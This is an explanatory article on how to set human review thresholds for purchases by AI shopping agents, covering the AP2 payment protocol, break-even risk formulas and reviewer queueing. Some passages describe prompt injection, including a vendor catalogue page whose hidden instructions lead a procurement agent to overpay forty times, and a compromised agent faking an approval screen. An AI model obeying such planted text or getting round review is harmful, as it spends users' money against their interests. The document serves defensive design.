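# Setting human review thresholds for purchases made by AI agents

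## How an AI agent's purchase reaches a human reviewer

An AI shopping agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that searches for goods, compares offers, fills a basket and pays on behalf of a person or a firm. Older shopping software recommended goods but left the buying to a person. When an agent can pay, somebody has to decide which purchases go through immediately and which need a person's approval. A review threshold is an amount of money, a risk score or both, above which a purchase waits for that approval. The reviewer may be the shopper or, in a company, a manager who did not instruct the agent.

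Stock can sell out or an offer can expire while an agent waits for human review, but if it doesn't wait, sellers or third parties may deceive it into buying the wrong thing. The size of each risk depends partly on where in the purchase a person can step in.

### One purchase, from instruction to payment

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for the messages that the parties to a purchase exchange, so that each of them can check the agent's authority to buy. Google announced it in September 2025, and working groups of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, are still standardising the current version, 0.2. This section uses AP2 as its example because the protocol's documentation describes every step. It follows a sample purchase from the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a pair of limited-edition trainers in women's size 9 for $199.

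The user wants the shoes, and the shopping agent finds them and assembles the order. The merchant sells them and signs the checkout, a record of the items, the price and the terms. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases a payment token after checking that the agent may use them. The merchant's payment processor collects the money through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the bank that issued the card (the issuer) approves or declines the payment. One company can fill several or all of these roles.

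AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* adds a role called the "trusted surface", the screen where the user sees what the agent proposes and gives consent. It must run on deterministic code with no language model, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. A compromised agent that generated its own approval screen could show the user one basket and collect a signature for another.

Consent takes the form of a mandate, a signed digital record of what the user has authorised the agent to buy or pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the network and the payment processor. Either kind can be closed, naming one finished transaction, or open, stating conditions that a later transaction must meet.

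In AP2's "human present" mode, the user signs closed mandates. The agent brings the merchant's signed checkout to the trusted surface, where the user reads it and approves it with a fingerprint or a similar check. The credential provider issues a token only after this approval. The merchant then compares the mandate with the checkout it signed, starts the payment and sends back a receipt. The approval latency is the time between the agent's request and the user's decision, during which the purchase is paused.

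In "human not present" mode, the agent must restate the task as it understands it, and the user confirms, signs open mandates and leaves. The sample mandates for the trainers permit one pair of that exact shoe, from one named merchant, for at most $200, and expire after an hour. The agent finds the shoes at $199 and signs the closed mandates with its own cryptographic key. The merchant's software checks the item and the seller against the user's conditions, and the credential provider's software checks the price and the payee. Both checks pass without a human seeing the purchase.

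Accounts of AP2 from 2025 use different names for the mandates. AP2's earlier home page described an "intent mandate", which set the conditions for a purchase in the user's absence, roughly as open mandates do today. A "cart mandate" covered the particular basket, as a closed checkout mandate does now. The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking-standards association, still uses the old terms. It objects that AP2 doesn't record which policy permitted a purchase or who approved the intent mandate. Both are obvious in a household, but companies should take the objection seriously because the person who wants the goods is often not the one who sets the threshold.

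Users do not control all the checkpoints at which a person may approve or refuse an agent's purchase. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, a merchant or credential provider can answer an autonomous purchase with an "unresolved constraint" error, which brings the user back to approve the finished checkout. A merchant can also require confirmation when the request is too vague to match to a specific product. AP2 also lets any party, including the issuer, challenge a payment through existing methods such as 3-D Secure, which banks use to ask cardholders to confirm online purchases. An agent's purchase may therefore face several review thresholds, set by parties with different risks.

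### The forms a threshold takes

The simplest rule sends every purchase to a person. The alternatives each let something through.

| Form | Which purchases wait | What passes without a look |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every purchase | All of them | Nothing |
| Amount limit | Any single purchase above, say, $200 | Any number of purchases at $199 |
| Cumulative budget | The purchase that would push the running total above, say, $1,000 | Everything before that, including one bad purchase at $900 |
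| Merchant list | Any purchase from a seller not on the list | Whatever a listed seller offers |
| Risk score | Any purchase that a model rates above a cut-off | Whatever the model rates as ordinary |

Combining these rules closes some of the gaps. An agent with a $200 limit per purchase and a $1,000 total budget can make five purchases at $199, but a sixth fails because it would exceed the budget. AP2's *Payment Mandate* directly supports the amount limit, the budget and the merchant list, as well as limits on dates, payment methods and how often the agent may reuse a mandate. A payment mandate can also include risk signals that the trusted surface collects, but none of the eight predefined constraints compares a risk score with a cut-off. A firm that wants such a rule must define a new constraint or compute the score outside the protocol.

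Even an amount limit can be ambiguous. The same AP2 page defines the maximum in cents but gives 100.50 as a sample value. Software that reads a limit in the wrong unit is off by a factor of 100.

A spending limit is the largest purchase or total that an agent may make without asking. How a system handles purchases above the limit matters as much as where the limit is set. Suppose the trainers cost $230 and the user has set a limit of $200. One system blocks the purchase by having the merchant or the credential provider return an error, and the user goes without shoes that may well have been worth $230 to them. Another system sends the user a message and lets them decide. Both systems have a spending limit, but only the second has a review threshold.

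Blocking purchases above a set limit takes no one's time and caps the loss from any one purchase, but it also stops every good purchase above the limit. Asking a person to approve them lets some of the good ones through, but it takes that person's attention, and the protection depends on their judgement. A firm can use both, for example by asking for approval above $200 and blocking everything above $2,000. The problem of setting a review threshold concerns the purchases between those two limits.

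### Two errors, and what counts as manipulation

Another AP2 example shows what can go wrong on each side. A user tells an agent to buy two concert tickets near the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000.

The first error, losing a sound deal, can happen when the user is in a meeting and the tickets sell out before they see the approval request, or when they look in time but wrongly refuse, perhaps because a genuine seller has an unfamiliar name.

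Now suppose the purchase does not wait for review, and a reseller has described seats at the back of the hall as "front section" in text that the agent reads. The agent pays $980. The purchase goes through because the price is under the cap, every signature is valid, and no merchant's software checks whether the seats are "near the main stage", which the user left to the agent to judge. This is the second error, in which a manipulated deal passes. Review may not prevent it, because a user who sees the same false description on the approval screen may also approve the seats. The trusted surface guarantees that the screen shows what the merchant signed, but not that the merchant told the truth.

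A manipulated purchase is one that the agent makes because a seller or a third party deceived it or steered it against its user's interest. The line between manipulation and ordinary selling is blurred, because AP2 expects merchants to send agents offers and suggestions for more expensive or additional items, and some of these will suit the user. Recommending a better shoe is ordinary selling. The recommendation becomes manipulation when it relies on a false claim, or on text planted to override the user's instructions, and leaves the user worse off.

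Agents also buy the wrong thing when no seller has deceived them. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports an exercise in which the card network Visa sent 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable suggestion or a purchase that met the shopper's needs. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted, or failed to ask an obvious question such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Because these are the agents' own mistakes, the 43% failure rate is a poor guide to how often sellers deceive agents, and anyone who uses it to calculate the risk of manipulation will set the threshold far too low.

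Theft is a separate problem, in which a criminal steals a card number or an agent's signing key and makes a purchase the user never requested. AP2's cryptography addresses this fairly directly. An open mandate specifies the public key of the agent that may use it, so a program that copies the mandate can't use it without the matching private key. The cryptography gives little protection against manipulation, in which the authorized agent signs for the wrong goods.

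A human reviewer may catch all three, so if catching manipulation alone justifies a threshold, catching the other two is an added benefit. They are worth counting separately because the threshold affects them differently. An agent's misunderstandings don't depend on where the user sets the limit, but a dishonest seller who guesses that purchases under $200 aren't reviewed can charge $199.

### How far autonomous buying has got

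As of late 2026, most of this has yet to happen, at least for consumers. The best-known new product, OpenAI's wallet for its agents, requires the user to approve every purchase. It launched on 13 November, at first only for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro who use dots, the personal assistant agents OpenAI had announced in September. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, added a similar approval step in October. The agent prepares the purchase and the buyer approves it, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for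 AI Shopping Agents*.

Agents are also gaining new ways to pay. TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* describes a British trial in November in which an agent paid for an order directly from a bank account. But some retailers, including Amazon, block outside shopping agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

AI agents' purchases still add up to very little money. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion, so agents accounted for about one dollar in 2,000. The $20 million figure doesn't separate orders that a person approved from orders that nobody saw, and the fully autonomous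 share must be smaller still. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, called shopping by AI agents "a three-month-old technology" and said that the people who use it seem to come back.

Shoppers are more willing to take advice from AI than to let it spend their money. Bisaha (2026) reports in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* that the National Retail Federation found 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend. According to Wahba, 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, and 23% trust it to handle transactions.

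A wallet that requires approval for every purchase has, in effect, a review threshold of zero. This is easy to defend while agents buy little and their owners are curious enough to watch. It gets harder as purchases multiply, because an agent that needs approval to buy a $12 phone cable saves its user very little trouble. Somebody will raise the threshold and will then have to decide which purchases should wait for approval, a decision AP2 leaves entirely to its users.

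## When one purchase is worth reviewing

When an agent is ready to make a purchase, such as a $200 pair of trainers, the buyer or a firm acting for the buyer can let it pay at once, send the purchase to a person for review, or refuse it. The best choice depends mostly on how likely it is that someone has deceived the agent. Comparing the average outcome of each choice shows how high that risk must be for review to be worth its cost.

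| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the purchase is manipulated | Varies |
| m | Gain from a sound purchase | $20 |
| L | Loss from a manipulated purchase | $200 |
| c | Cost of one review | $0.50 |
| w | Lapse probability: the chance that the deal is gone before the reviewer decides | 5% |
| q | Catch rate: the share of manipulated purchases that the reviewer refuses | 45% or 75.8% |
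| f | Wrongful refusal rate: the share of sound purchases that the reviewer refuses | 8.3% or 14.2% |

The dollar amounts and the 5% are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The values of q and f come from a study of human reviewers. The weaker reviewer has q = 45% and f = 8.3%, and the better one has q = 75.8% and f = 14.2%, catching far more manipulated purchases but also refusing more sound ones.

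The gain m is what the purchase is worth to the buyer beyond its price, compared with the next-best option. Someone who would have paid $220 for the $200 trainers gains $20. The loss L is the worst case, in which the buyer pays $200 and gets nothing useful. The review cost of fifty cents covers about a minute of a person's time at $30 an hour, but the actual cost is higher when purchases have to wait for the same reviewer. The lapse probability depends on how fast offers expire and how long people take to answer.

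### Three choices and two cut-offs

If the agent pays at once, a sound purchase brings the buyer m with probability 1 − p, and a manipulated one costs L with probability p. The average outcome is

(1 − p)m − pL.

Refusing outright yields 0, because the buyer keeps the money and goes without the goods.

Under review, a sound purchase has to clear two hurdles. The deal must still be open when the reviewer decides, which has probability 1 − w, and the reviewer must not wrongly refuse it, which has probability 1 − f. A manipulated purchase does harm only if it is still open and the reviewer misses it, which has probability 1 − q. The review costs c either way, so the average outcome is

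(1 − p)(1 − w)(1 − f)m − p(1 − w)(1 − q)L − c.

Two abbreviations make the comparison easier to read. Let A = 1 − (1 − w)(1 − q), the share of manipulated purchases that review stops, whether the reviewer refuses them or the offer runs out. Let B = 1 − (1 − w)(1 − f), the share of sound purchases that review stops in the same ways. Subtracting the value of paying at once from the value of review leaves

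pLA − (1 − p)mB − c.

In words, review is worth the losses it prevents, less the good deals it destroys and the reviewer's time. It beats paying at once when this amount is at least zero, which rearranges to the break-even rule:

p ≥ (mB + c) / (LA + mB).

At high risk, even review is a bad bet, because the reviewer misses too many manipulated purchases. Setting the value of review equal to zero gives the upper cut-off, above which the agent should simply refuse:

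p = (m(1 − B) − c) / (m(1 − B) + L(1 − A)).

With the weaker reviewer, A is about 0.478 and B is about 0.129. The break-even rule gives a lower cut-off of (2.58 + 0.50) / (95.50 + 2.58), or about 3.1%, and the upper cut-off is about 13.9%. With the better reviewer, review is worthwhile when the risk is between about 2.7% and 25.4%. The next table shows the average outcome of each choice at several levels of risk.

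| Probability of manipulation | Pay at once | Weaker reviewer | Better reviewer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $17.80 | $15.70 | $15.18 | Pay |
| 5% | $9.00 | $10.83 | $12.69 | Review |
| 10% | −$2.00 | $4.73 | $9.57 | Review |
| 20% | −$24.00 | −$7.46 | $3.35 | Review if the reviewer is the better one, otherwise refuse |
| 30% | −$46.00 | −$19.65 | −$2.88 | Refuse |

At a risk of 1%, the better reviewer does slightly worse than the weaker one because nearly every purchase is sound and the better reviewer refuses more of the sound ones. The improvement in q barely moves the lower cut-off but nearly doubles the upper one, so the main benefit of paying for better reviewers is that the firm can review risky purchases it would otherwise have to refuse.

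Review has its biggest advantage at p = m/(m + L), about 9.1% here, where paying and refusing are equally good. Its value at that point is (1 − w)(q − f)mL/(m + L) − c. Before subtracting the 50-cent review cost, this is $6.34 for the weaker reviewer and $10.64 for the better one. If a review cost more than that, it would not be worth conducting at any p, so there would be no middle region. A reviewer who refuses sound and manipulated purchases equally often (q = f) is worth nothing, because the first term is then zero.

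The formula's assumption that manipulated offers lapse as often as honest ones slightly favors review, because a fraudster can keep a fake offer open for as long as the reviewer needs. If fake offers never lapse, the weaker reviewer's lower cut-off rises from 3.1% to 3.3%, a change small enough to ignore.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule comes from the "reject option" in pattern recognition, which lets a program decline to classify an unclear case. Chow worked out the best rule for declining in 1970, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives its two-class form. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for declining, the program should decline whenever the probability of the positive class lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it decides only when it is more than 80% sure, and whether it is 88% or 96% sure makes no difference. Similarly,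 applying a review threshold only requires knowing which side of the cut-off a purchase's risk falls on, not the exact risk.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining to decide, which amounts to assuming that the reviewer is always right and never late. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) derives the version with unequal penalties for a system that predicts heart disease and refers unclear cases to people. If the penalty is 1 for a review, 5 for a false alarm and 20 for a missed case, the system should refer every patient whose risk is between 5% and 80%.

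For a perfect, instant reviewer (q = 1, f = 0 and w = 0), the purchase rule gives the same formulas: a lower cut-off of c/L and an upper one of 1 − c/m. Such a reviewer would be worth asking about the trainers at any risk between 0.25% and 97.5%. With the weaker human reviewer, that range shrinks to between 3.1% and 13.9%. Little of this is due to the 50-cent cost of the review, since the lower cut-off would still be 2.6% if the weaker reviewer worked for free. Near the lower cut-off, good deals lost to review account for about five-sixths of its cost to the buyer.

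*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) models a doctor who has an imperfect test for a disease. The doctor withholds treatment when disease is unlikely, treats without testing when it is very likely, and tests in between. Reviewing a purchase has the same structure, with manipulation in place of disease, refusal in place of treatment and the human reviewer in place of the test. The formulas in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) match the two cut-offs above exactly when w and c are zero.

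Mungan objects in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this model treats a test's accuracy as fixed. Many tests return a number, and the best cutoff between positive and negative depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Ignoring this leads to too little testing. The objection plausibly applies to purchases too, because reviewers can refuse more readily when they know a purchase is risky and be more lenient when they know it is probably fine. A firm that shows reviewers the estimated risk may find review worthwhile over a somewhat wider range than fixed values of q and f suggest.

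### From a risk to an amount

A limit in dollars is easier to explain than a limit in percentages, and the break-even rule can supply one. Suppose, as with the trainers, that a sound purchase gains the buyer 10% of its price and a manipulated one loses all of it. Writing x for the price, review beats paying at once when

x ≥ c / (pA − 0.1(1 − p)B),

provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive. If it isn't, review never pays.

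| Probability of manipulation | Review starts at (weaker reviewer) | Review starts at (better reviewer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never | Never |
| 2% | Never | Never |
| 3% | $274 | $97 |
| 5% | $43 | $24 |
| 8% | $19 | $11 |

Counterintuitively, the first two rows show that even a $20,000 price doesn't by itself justify review at a risk of 1%. The good deals that review destroys grow with the price just as the prevented losses do. For a $2,000 laptop at a risk of 1%, the weaker reviewer prevents an average of $9.55 in losses and destroys $25.51 in good deals. At ten times the price, both figures are ten times as large. The price matters only because the 50-cent cost stays the same, so it is a smaller share of a bigger purchase. Once that share is negligible, raising the price further doesn't affect whether review is worthwhile.

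If the risk is below rB/(A + rB), where r is the gain divided by the loss, no purchase amount justifies review. With r at 10%, this floor is about 2.6% for the weaker reviewer and 2.3% for the better one. *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (European Banking Authority [EBA], 2025) put fraud in the European Economic Area at around 0.002% of the value of transactions in 2024, less than a thousandth of the floor. That figure covers every kind of payment and is a share of value, so it can't be used as p. But it suggests that human review of agents' purchases makes sense only if agents are much easier to fool than existing payment systems, or if suspicious purchases can be identified beforehand.

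The floor depends heavily on the assumed gain. A company restocking printer paper from interchangeable suppliers might gain only 2% of the price by taking one offer over the next-best one. The floor then falls to about 0.5%, and at a risk of 1% it is worth asking the weaker reviewer about any purchase over $225. The floor is higher for a buyer who can return bad goods and lose only a fifth of the price. If the gain is still 10%, that buyer's floor is about 12%. Firms should therefore work out m and L separately for each category of purchase before they debate the limit.

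These are reasons not to set review limits by amount alone. Suppose a firm reviews every purchase above $500. It would review a $2,000 laptop from a familiar shop, where the risk may be 1% and review loses money on average, but not a $60 order from an unknown seller, where the risk may be 5% and review would help. An amount limit works well only when purchases carry similar risks and those risks are above the floor.

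The design handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines amount and risk in a way the arithmetic doesn't support. Its rule is that an agent asks a person when its chance of success falls below a fixed confidence level, when the action is irreversible, or when the cost exceeds an autonomous spending limit. A purchase over the limit therefore needs review however safe it is. The handbook also gives purchases as an example of irreversible actions, so read literally, the rule requires review of every purchase and the spending limit has no effect.

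A better combination lowers the risk cut-off as the price rises. With the weaker reviewer and a gain of 10%, a $20 purchase should wait for review once its risk reaches about 7.7%. The cut-off falls to about 4.7% at $50, 3.1% at $200 and 2.7% at $1,000. Below about $16, review is not worthwhile at any level of risk, and the agent should either buy or refuse without it. A firm could put these numbers in a short table and have software look up the cut-off for each order.

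### How good the estimate of risk has to be

Near the floor, small errors in p change the review threshold a lot. If a firm thinks the risk is 3% when it is really 5%, it starts reviewing at $274 instead of $43. If it thinks the risk is 2%, it reviews nothing. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case. A firm might similarly use different cut-offs for electronics and event tickets if its risk score is too low for one of them.

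One option is to let the agent estimate the risk itself and ask for help when its confidence is low. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how well language models do this. They derive a cut-off, equivalent to Chow's, for an agent that can hand its decision to a person. The agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever that chance is below 75%.

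Researchers gave eight models decisions with known human answers, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model made a prediction and, given a stated accuracy for that kind of case, chose whether to act on it or hand the decision over. The accuracy at which a model was equally likely to act or hand over varied from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 91% for four of the others. Neither model size nor model family predicted the difference. When the researchers withheld the stated accuracy, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

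Instructions helped some of the models. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini the relative costs and let it reason for longer, it chose correctly whether to ask 87% of the time, up from 65%. Training another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to calculate the expected cost step by step raised its score to almost 100%, but the score fell to about 84% when the accuracy wasn't stated. None of these models was among the strongest by late 2026, and newer ones may be better at judging themselves. Even so, the results support giving an agent an explicit cost rule rather than relying on its default caution.

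However, the experiment did not include an adversary trying to manipulate the agent. A seller who convinces the agent that a fake pair of trainers is genuine also convinces it that no review is needed. The estimate of p for manipulation should therefore come from a source that doesn't rely on what the seller tells the agent, such as the seller's history or a separate risk model.

Instinct is also a poor substitute for calculation. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies that asked clinicians how likely tuberculosis must be before they would treat it. The intuitive answers ranged from 20% to 50%, while calculations based on the harms and benefits mostly gave 2% to 3%. One explanation is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. It's hard to say which way the same feeling would push a manager setting a review threshold, who might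 dread either approving a fake order or losing a good deal. But if instinct can be wrong by a factor of ten in medicine, a round number like $500 needs to be backed by a calculation.

### Losses that hurt more than their price

The calculation so far treats a $20,000 loss as exactly 100 times as bad as a $200 loss, but for most people it is worse than that. Cui and colleagues make the general criticism that an average counts rare catastrophic mistakes only in proportion to their size and frequency. This is the best reason to hold large purchases for review even when the risk is low, and it can be checked.

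A standard way to represent risk aversion is logarithmic utility, under which losing half of one's money is as bad as doubling it is good. At a risk of 1% and with the weaker reviewer, review is worthwhile only if a loss weighs at least about 27 times as much as the gain. If the gain is 10% of the price, a loss weighs about ten times as much when the purchase is small relative to the buyer's wealth, and the ratio reaches 27 only when the purchase takes about 90% of everything the buyer owns. Ordinary risk aversion therefore hardly changes the answer for trainers or laptops.

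A single purchase can be worth reviewing if losing the money would cause further damage, such as a small shop missing its payroll or a household missing its rent. L then includes that damage as well as the price. At a risk of 1%, review becomes worthwhile once the total damage is about 2.7 times the price. A shop that would suffer $40,000 of damage from a failed $10,000 order should review that order, but a large company placing the same order need not. This supports an amount limit based on the buyer's reserves, rather than one that a software vendor applies to every customer.

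An amount limit also makes sense if larger purchases attract more attacks, because p then rises with the price. Payment data offer some support for this. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reports that the average fraudulent card payment was €106, against €65 for card payments overall. Fraud's share of the total value was therefore about 1.6 times its share of the number of payments. Some of that gap may come from the kind of payment rather than its size, since card fraud was about 24 times more likely in cross-border transactions than in domestic ones. A risk score that includes the seller's country might account for much of the risk that seems to come from the amount.

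Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk is 1% for a $100 purchase and doubles each time the price goes up tenfold, to 2% at $1,000 and 4% at $10,000. Review then becomes worthwhile at about $2,600 with the weaker reviewer and $1,800 with the better one. Even this modest rise in risk sets a minimum amount for review, whereas a constant 1% gave none. That amount depends almost entirely on how fast the risk grows, which a firm can learn only from its own records or someone else's.

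### When one mistake leads to others

The break-even rule treats every purchase separately, but a web page that fools an agent once may fool it again the next day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose agent can reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees per order. A vendor's catalogue page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and pays 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review, always within the limit. If each order is for the full 50,000 rupees, the manufacturer overpays by about 333,000 rupees in total.

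Their model of this problem gives the average cost per action when an agent takes a share a of its actions without review:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

Here c is again the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action before any errors spread, and β measures how strongly errors spread from one unreviewed action to others.

If errors don't spread, β is zero and the cost is a straight line in a. Each additional unreviewed action saves c and adds h, however many others there are. The cost is therefore lowest at one end of the line, so the firm should review everything if h is greater than c and nothing if h is smaller.

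When β is positive, each additional unreviewed action also makes the other unreviewed ones more harmful. The slope of the cost curve is −c + h + 2βha, and setting it to zero gives

a* = (c − h) / (2βh).

The curve bends upwards, so this is the cheapest point whenever it lies between 0 and 1, which requires h < c < h(1 + 2β). The first unreviewed action adds harm of only h, which is less than the cost of reviewing it, but the last adds h(1 + 2β) because its errors can affect many other unreviewed actions. The firm should stop removing reviews when the added harm equals c.

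Suppose c = $0.50 and β = 1.5. If h is a third of c, the formula gives a* = 0.67, so the firm should review a third of its actions. The average cost is then 39 cents, compared with 42 cents with no review and 50 cents with full review. (The book prints a* = 0.78 for this case, which corresponds to h = 0.3c.) If h is 0.8 of c, the best share of unreviewed actions falls to 8%. In both cases, the firm loses little if its choice of a is only roughly right.

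The model leaves out lost deals and reviewers' mistakes, but the earlier figures account for both. For the trainers at a risk of 1%, the weaker reviewer prevents 95.5 cents of losses per purchase, but the review costs $3.05, including $2.55 from lost good deals. If losses don't spread, the firm should review none of these purchases. If the preventable losses spread with β = 1.5, it should review about 27% of them. Partial review also suits the manufacturer, because a single catch can expose the page that misled the agent. If the weaker reviewer checked a random third of its orders, and each review had an independent 45% chance of spotting the trick, the manufacturer would discover it after about seven orders on average instead of forty.

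The weak point is β, since the value of 1.5 is only an illustration and Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated their model's parameters. They suggest that readers log an agent's actions for a week, mark each one as reviewed or unreviewed and as correct or harmful, and estimate h/c and β from the log. A week is probably too short for a firm whose agent makes a few dozen purchases a week, because at a risk of 1% the log would usually contain no manipulated purchases.

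## Estimating the deals lost to waiting

The trainers example used an invented lapse probability of 5%. To estimate the real one, a firm needs to know how quickly the deals it wants disappear, which depends mostly on what the agent is buying, and how long its reviewers take to answer, which depends mostly on how the firm organises its reviews.

### What makes a deal lapse

| Cause | Purchases that suffer most | Purchases that barely suffer |
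|---|---|---|
| The price moves | Flights, hotel rooms, shares | Goods under a fixed-price contract |
| Stock runs out | Limited editions, sale items | Supplies that many sellers carry |
| A rival buys first | Second-hand goods, event tickets | Software licences |
| The offer expires | Flash sales, negotiated quotes | Standing catalogue prices |
| The user gives up | Tonight's dinner, last-minute gifts | Scheduled restocking |

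Review delays do little harm to renewals and restocking because the buyer knows about these purchases in advance. An agent can send a subscription that renews on the 30th to the reviewer on the 20th, and an office with two weeks of printer paper left loses nothing if an order waits overnight. For these purchases, w is close to zero.

A price rise often makes a deal worse without ending it. If $200 trainers go up to $205 during the wait, a buyer who values them at $220 gains $15 instead of $20. The buyer loses a quarter of the gain, so a firm can count the price rise as a quarter of a lost deal.

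The lapse rate h is the average number of lapses per hour of waiting. A firm can measure it by having software keep checking the price and stock of offers its agent has found, including those the agent bought at once or passed over. Dividing the number of lapses by the total hours of watching gives h. If the software records 35 lapses among 400 offers over a total of 700 hours, h is 0.05 per hour. The total has to include the hours spent watching offers that never lapsed, or h will be too high. Each category of purchase needs its own rate, because an average over concert tickets and printer paper would be inaccurate for both.

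### From waiting time to lapse probability

Suppose one reviewer can handle r requests an hour and a requests arrive each hour. The mean approval latency, including the time the reviewer spends on the request itself, is

1 / (r − a) hours,

and the chance that the deal lapses first is

w = h / (h + r − a).

These formulas assume that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, that the reviewer takes them in order, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and few long ones. They also assume that the reviewer spends time on requests whose deals have already lapsed. The total wait is then exponential too, so the chance of a decision in the next minute is the same however long a request has already waited. Decisions come at a rate of r − a and lapses at a rate of h, so the chance that a deal lapses before a decision is h / (h + r − a). If a reaches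 r, the backlog grows without limit.

With r = 40, a request takes a minute and a half to handle on average. The table shows what happens as the reviewer gets busier.

| Requests per hour | Mean wait | w if h = 1 | w if h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.1 minutes | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 24 | 3.8 minutes | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| 36 | 15 minutes | 20% | 2.4% |
| 39 | 1 hour | 50% | 9.1% |

Tripling the arrivals from 12 to 36 makes the wait seven times as long. For the trainers and the weaker reviewer, the increase raises the break-even risk from 2.9% to 5.0%. If dishonest sellers keep their offers open for as long as the review takes, the break-even risk at 36 arrivals is 6.1%.

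Real handling times may vary more than the exponential distribution allows, which lengthens the wait. If a new tool lets the reviewer clear nine requests in ten in 20 seconds, but the tenth takes 11 minutes, the average handling time falls from 1.5 to 1.4 minutes. At 36 requests an hour, however, the mean wait rises from 15 minutes to about 24, because other requests queue behind the slow ones. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models human teams that check AI-assisted work, likewise finds that the average wait can rise while the human time per task falls. A firm that buys software to speed up its reviewers should therefore measure the wait as well as the handling time.

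Some firms also set a deadline for the reviewer. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into the software that runs AI agents, gives the example of purchase orders of €50,000 or more, which wait up to ten minutes for a procurement manager. If nobody answers, the software refuses the order. With 12 requests an hour, fewer than 1% would still be waiting after ten minutes. With 36 an hour, 51% would, and the deadline would cause far more lost deals than the market does. The 51% figure would be lower if expired requests left the queue and freed the reviewer's time.

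*SARC* counts review as ineffective when the average wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action. Review can pass this test and still come too late for many requests, because many waits are longer than the average. At 33 requests an hour, the average wait is 8.6 minutes, which is within the ten-minute limit, but 31% of requests would wait longer than ten minutes.

Refusing a purchase is also not always best when the reviewer doesn't answer in time. *SARC* requires refusal because approving unanswered requests would switch off review whenever the queue is long. That makes sense for a €50,000 order. For the trainers, though, paying without review is better than refusing as long as the risk is below about 9%, so an unanswered request with a 5% risk should go through. But a dishonest seller who knows this could flood the reviewer with requests and wait for them to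 time out. A firm that approves low-risk requests on timeout should at least cap how many it approves this way each day.

### When the reviewer is away

Many waits happen because the reviewer is asleep, in a meeting or away for the weekend, rather than because of a queue. In *AllPath*, Zhang (2026) describes a personal AI agent that has traded shares since August 2026 in a paper account, which follows live market prices but holds no real money. Every night the agent goes over its day and may propose changes to its trading rules.

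From 11 to 27 August, six of these proposals went to the operator, Zhang, who approved four and rejected two. The median wait for a decision was 8.8 hours, with a range of 11 minutes to 80.7 hours, and the longest wait spanned a weekend. Six requests in two and a half weeks are too few to form a queue, so the formula would have predicted a wait barely longer than the time it takes to read a proposal. The delay came from the operator's hours, because the agent made its proposals after the market closed and in practice Zhang answered the next morning.

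The chance of losing a deal during such waits depends on its lapse rate, h. Over 8.8 hours, a deal with a lapse rate of 1 per hour is almost certain to lapse, while one with a rate of 0.01 per hour has about an 8% chance of lapsing. Over 80.7 hours, even the second deal is more likely than not to lapse.

The agent's share orders resemble purchases more closely than its rule changes do, but only 12 orders went through the approval queue, and Zhang approved 11. In a note to itself, the agent put the approval lag at about 20 to 120 minutes for volatile shares and listed two trades that had missed their trigger prices. It sold shares in the chipmaker Micron at $1,038 when its rule was to sell above $1,050, and bought some at $1,034 when its rule was to buy below $1,030. Both trades went through at prices 1.1% and 0.4% worse than intended, so the delay cost money but didn't lose either deal. A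 1% worse price takes away a tenth of the gain on a purchase that gains 10% of its price, and half the gain on the printer paper, which gains 2%.

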